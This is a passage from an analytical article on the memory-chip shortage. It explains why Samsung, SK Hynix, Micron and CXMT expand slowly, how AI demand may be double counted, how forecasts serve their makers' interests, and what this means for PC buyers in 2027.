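2. **Building.** The shell and the clean room take around two years. A clean room is a hall with air so well filtered that dust doesn't ruin the circuits. Every production machine has to stand in one, so a maker whose clean rooms are full cannot add machines at any price.
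3. **Machines.** A factory needs hundreds of them, and the makers of the most advanced ones have waiting lists. Engineers then spend months installing and adjusting them.
4. **Production.** The first wafers take about three months, and large customers test the chips before they order in volume.

Micron broke ground on a factory in Idaho in September 2022. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after breaking ground, although it had little reason to hurry during the slump. It expected its New York site to supply chips only from 2030. SK Hynix began building its first factory at Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2025 and planned to finish the building in May 2027.

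Samsung drew the same conclusion in October, when it told investors that extra spending by chip makers in 2027 would hardly raise output in 2028 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). So even if Altman had persuaded every maker to double its investment on the day he spoke, PC buyers in 2027 would have noticed little difference.

Existing factories have no spare capacity either. Samsung's memory lines ran for 100% of the available time from January to September, according to its filing. Makers can still increase output by moving those lines to a newer process, which makes smaller memory cells and so fits more of them on each wafer. Micron says its newest process yields over 30% more bits per wafer than the previous one.

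Suppose a maker converts a third of its lines in a year. Once they are all running again, its output is about 10% higher. But if each converted line stops for six weeks while engineers change the machines, the maker first loses nearly 4% of a year's output. Newer processes also need more steps, so the same clean room turns out fewer wafers.

HBM offsets some of the gain. Samsung said the chips in the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, would be larger and need more layers of metal wiring, so each gigabyte of HBM will displace even more ordinary DRAM than it does now.

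Memory makers are expanding more slowly than their customers would like, though estimates of how fast output is growing differ widely. Samsung expected its DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to rise by a mid-single-digit percentage in the third quarter, according to Kyal. Growth of 5% a quarter would compound to about 22% in a year, close to Micron's forecast for the industry in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply growth of only about 4% in the year to the third quarter.

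### Demand that may vanish

Altman himself gave the makers a reason for caution. *'AI 단기 거품론' 시인한 올트먼… "장기적으론 수요 폭발* (박 and 임, 2026) quotes from a record of the questions and answers at his October 31 meeting with Samsung's executives. He told them that some of the demand for memory and data centers was double counted. He also said that only OpenAI and Anthropic were really driving large increases in demand, so supply shocks and unsettled periods could follow.

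He was talking about neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI processors. If OpenAI asks three of them to quote for the same 100,000 processors, and each reserves memory for the job, memory makers see demand for 300,000 processors' worth of memory. When OpenAI picks one, two-thirds of that demand disappears.

Altman repeated the warning at a Semafor event in November. *Sam Altman: Υπολογίζεται διπλά η ζήτηση για AI chips* (Amprazis, 2026) reports that Samsung replied that it saw no bubble and that independent neoclouds were only 8% of the market. This addresses the point about neoclouds but not the one about OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon or Microsoft may also be buying memory for servers that OpenAI and Anthropic will rent, and would need less of it if either AI company ran short of money. Jie reported that Altman had arrived in South Korea needing to raise billions and find enough chips.

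Altman told Samsung that demand would grow enormously in the long run and that the supply chain needed more investment. The heaviest user of OpenAI's models processed about 100,000 tokens a month in early 2020 and 100 billion a month in early 2026. His call for investment suits OpenAI, because a glut would make its memory cheaper and the makers would bear the loss. His warning about double counting is more credible, since it weakens his own case for building.

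A small error in forecasting demand can turn a shortage into a glut. The table starts from Gartner's forecast of a 6.3% shortfall in 2026 and assumes supply grows 20% a year. Demand here means what customers would buy if prices stayed the same.

| Growth in demand | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 10% short | 14% short |
| 20% a year | 6% short | 6% short |
| 15% a year | 2% short | 2% surplus |
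| 10% a year | 2% surplus | 12% surplus |

A maker that approves a factory now has to guess which row it will be in when the factory opens. Samsung's shares fell on the day it announced record profits, as investors also questioned how long the boom would last, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). The chip division's profit was below forecasts, which may also have contributed to the fall.

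Long contracts reduce the risk of expanding. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung has signed multiyear supply agreements with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. Samsung wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030. That would give it much less reason to fear an empty factory, as long as the customers can pay. Advance payments would protect it better, because it would already have the money if a customer ran into financial trouble, but 권's report doesn't mention any.

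### Profit from scarcity

A less flattering explanation is that memory makers expand slowly because scarcity is profitable. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270% above its 2025 average, and its memory revenue in those nine months was more than three times that of all of 2025.

A large maker can benefit from holding back even if it never speaks to its rivals. Let s be its share of the world's output and e the elasticity of demand, as in the estimate of OpenAI's effect on prices. If the maker adds a small amount x to world output, then:

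change in the maker's revenue ≈ x × (1/s − 1/e)

The first term is the extra memory the maker sells, and the second is the fall in price on everything it sells. Expansion raises its revenue only if s is smaller than e. The table shows the effect of one maker adding 1% to world output, using third-quarter revenue shares to approximate shares of output.

| Maker | Share | Change in revenue if e = 0.2 | Change in revenue if e = 0.3 |
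|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% | −2.4% | −0.7% |
| SK Hynix | 29% | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Micron | 21% | −0.2% | +1.4% |
| CXMT | 9% | +6.1% | +7.8% |

Samsung would earn less if it produced more, even before paying for the factory, while CXMT would earn much more because the resulting fall in prices would mostly hurt its rivals.

This reasoning applies over a year or two. Over a longer period, buyers can find ways to use less memory, which raises e. A maker that doesn't expand while its rivals do also ends up with both a lower price and a smaller share. Samsung therefore has good reason to add capacity for 2029 but little reason to add it sooner.

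Samsung's payments to shareholders fit this explanation. *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026) puts the dividend for the third quarter alone at 30 trillion won, while investment averaged 19 trillion won a quarter from January to September. Samsung will decide in January what to do about further shareholder returns of around 75 trillion won, according to *삼성전자 분기 영업익 107조 시대…'75조' 주주환원 향방 1월 결정* (김, 2026).

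Memory makers have also fixed prices before. In 2005, Samsung pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to a $300 million fine. Hynix (now SK Hynix) agreed to a $185 million fine. In 2010, the European Commission fined nine chip makers a total of €331 million for similar conduct, but did not fine Micron because it had reported the cartel. Those cases concerned prices around the turn of the century. They make suspicion reasonable, but they are not evidence of a cartel in 2026, and the arithmetic above shows that makers could have reason to expand slowly without one.

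Contrary Research also reports that Korean makers have put working machines into storage. This is a result of US policy more than of a plan to raise prices. The makers used to resell old equipment, but stopped because they feared US retaliation if it reached companies close to China. The stored machines could have helped smaller producers of older memory.

With full production lines and a 60% rise in investment, Samsung doesn't seem to be deliberately withholding memory now. It has the cash to invest even more in future factories, and long contracts would cover much of the risk, so it may be holding back to keep memory scarce. But fear of another glut would also explain why it doesn't invest more.

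### Subsidies and CXMT

Governments have paid for some expansion. In December 2024 the United States awarded Micron up to about $6.2 billion for its factories in Idaho and New York. That is a tenth of what Samsung plans to invest in 2026. Memory makers are no longer short of cash, so faster permits and power connections would probably do more for supply than another grant.

CXMT has the best reason to expand quickly, and it makes the DDR5 and LPDDR5 that PCs use. Based on its 9% share of revenue, raising its output by half would add about 4.5% to the world's supply, most of the shortfall that Gartner forecast. The effect could be larger, because CXMT sells less of the expensive HBM than its rivals do, so its share of output may be higher than its share of revenue.

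However, US export rules limit the chipmaking machines CXMT can buy, and Chinese AI companies want its memory too. PC owners outside China could benefit from CXMT without buying its memory, because each Chinese laptop that uses it leaves more Samsung or Micron memory for other buyers.

### Forecasts and buying a PC in 2027

Nearly all forecasts of a long shortage come from companies that profit from it. Samsung warned in the summer that shortages would intensify through 2028, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung Warns Chip Shortages May Persist Till 2028*. In October it said AI demand would outgrow supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. Micron has warned that the shortage could last until 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Sam Altman a Samsung vezetőivel tárgyalt* (2026).

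| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Wider gap in 2027, supply still tight in 2028 | Sells memory and is negotiating long contracts |
| Micron | Shortage possibly until 2028 | Sells memory |
| TrendForce | Slower price rises after 2026 | Sells research to the industry |
| Altman | Swings in the short term, huge demand later | Buys memory and wants more of it made |

Samsung gains if people believe its 2028 forecast, because a customer who expects three more years of shortage will sign a long contract sooner and at a higher price. Samsung attributed the forecast to market-research firms, but those firms get much of their information from memory makers and their customers. The part about supply is still believable, because a factory can't open in 2027 unless construction has already started, but the part about demand is much less certain.

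New factories are therefore unlikely to lower memory prices for PC buyers in 2027. Under TrendForce's forecast, prices would keep rising, but more slowly. A drop that year would more likely come from AI companies cutting their orders. Long contracts could make the drop sharper in shops, because makers would have to sell whatever their contract customers didn't take there.

PC makers are unlikely to absorb the cost in the meantime. Samsung's phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, partly because of memory prices, even though another Samsung division makes the memory.

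Anyone who needs a PC early in 2027 should therefore buy it then, with enough memory for the work they already do. People whose old machines still work can wait, but they are betting that AI demand will fall.

The owner of a desktop or laptop with memory slots can start with a single 16 GB module and add a second if prices fall. A single module moves data half as fast as two, which matters little for office work but would halve the speed of a local language model. Buyers of thin laptops with soldered memory can't add more later, so they have to buy all they will need at 2027 prices.
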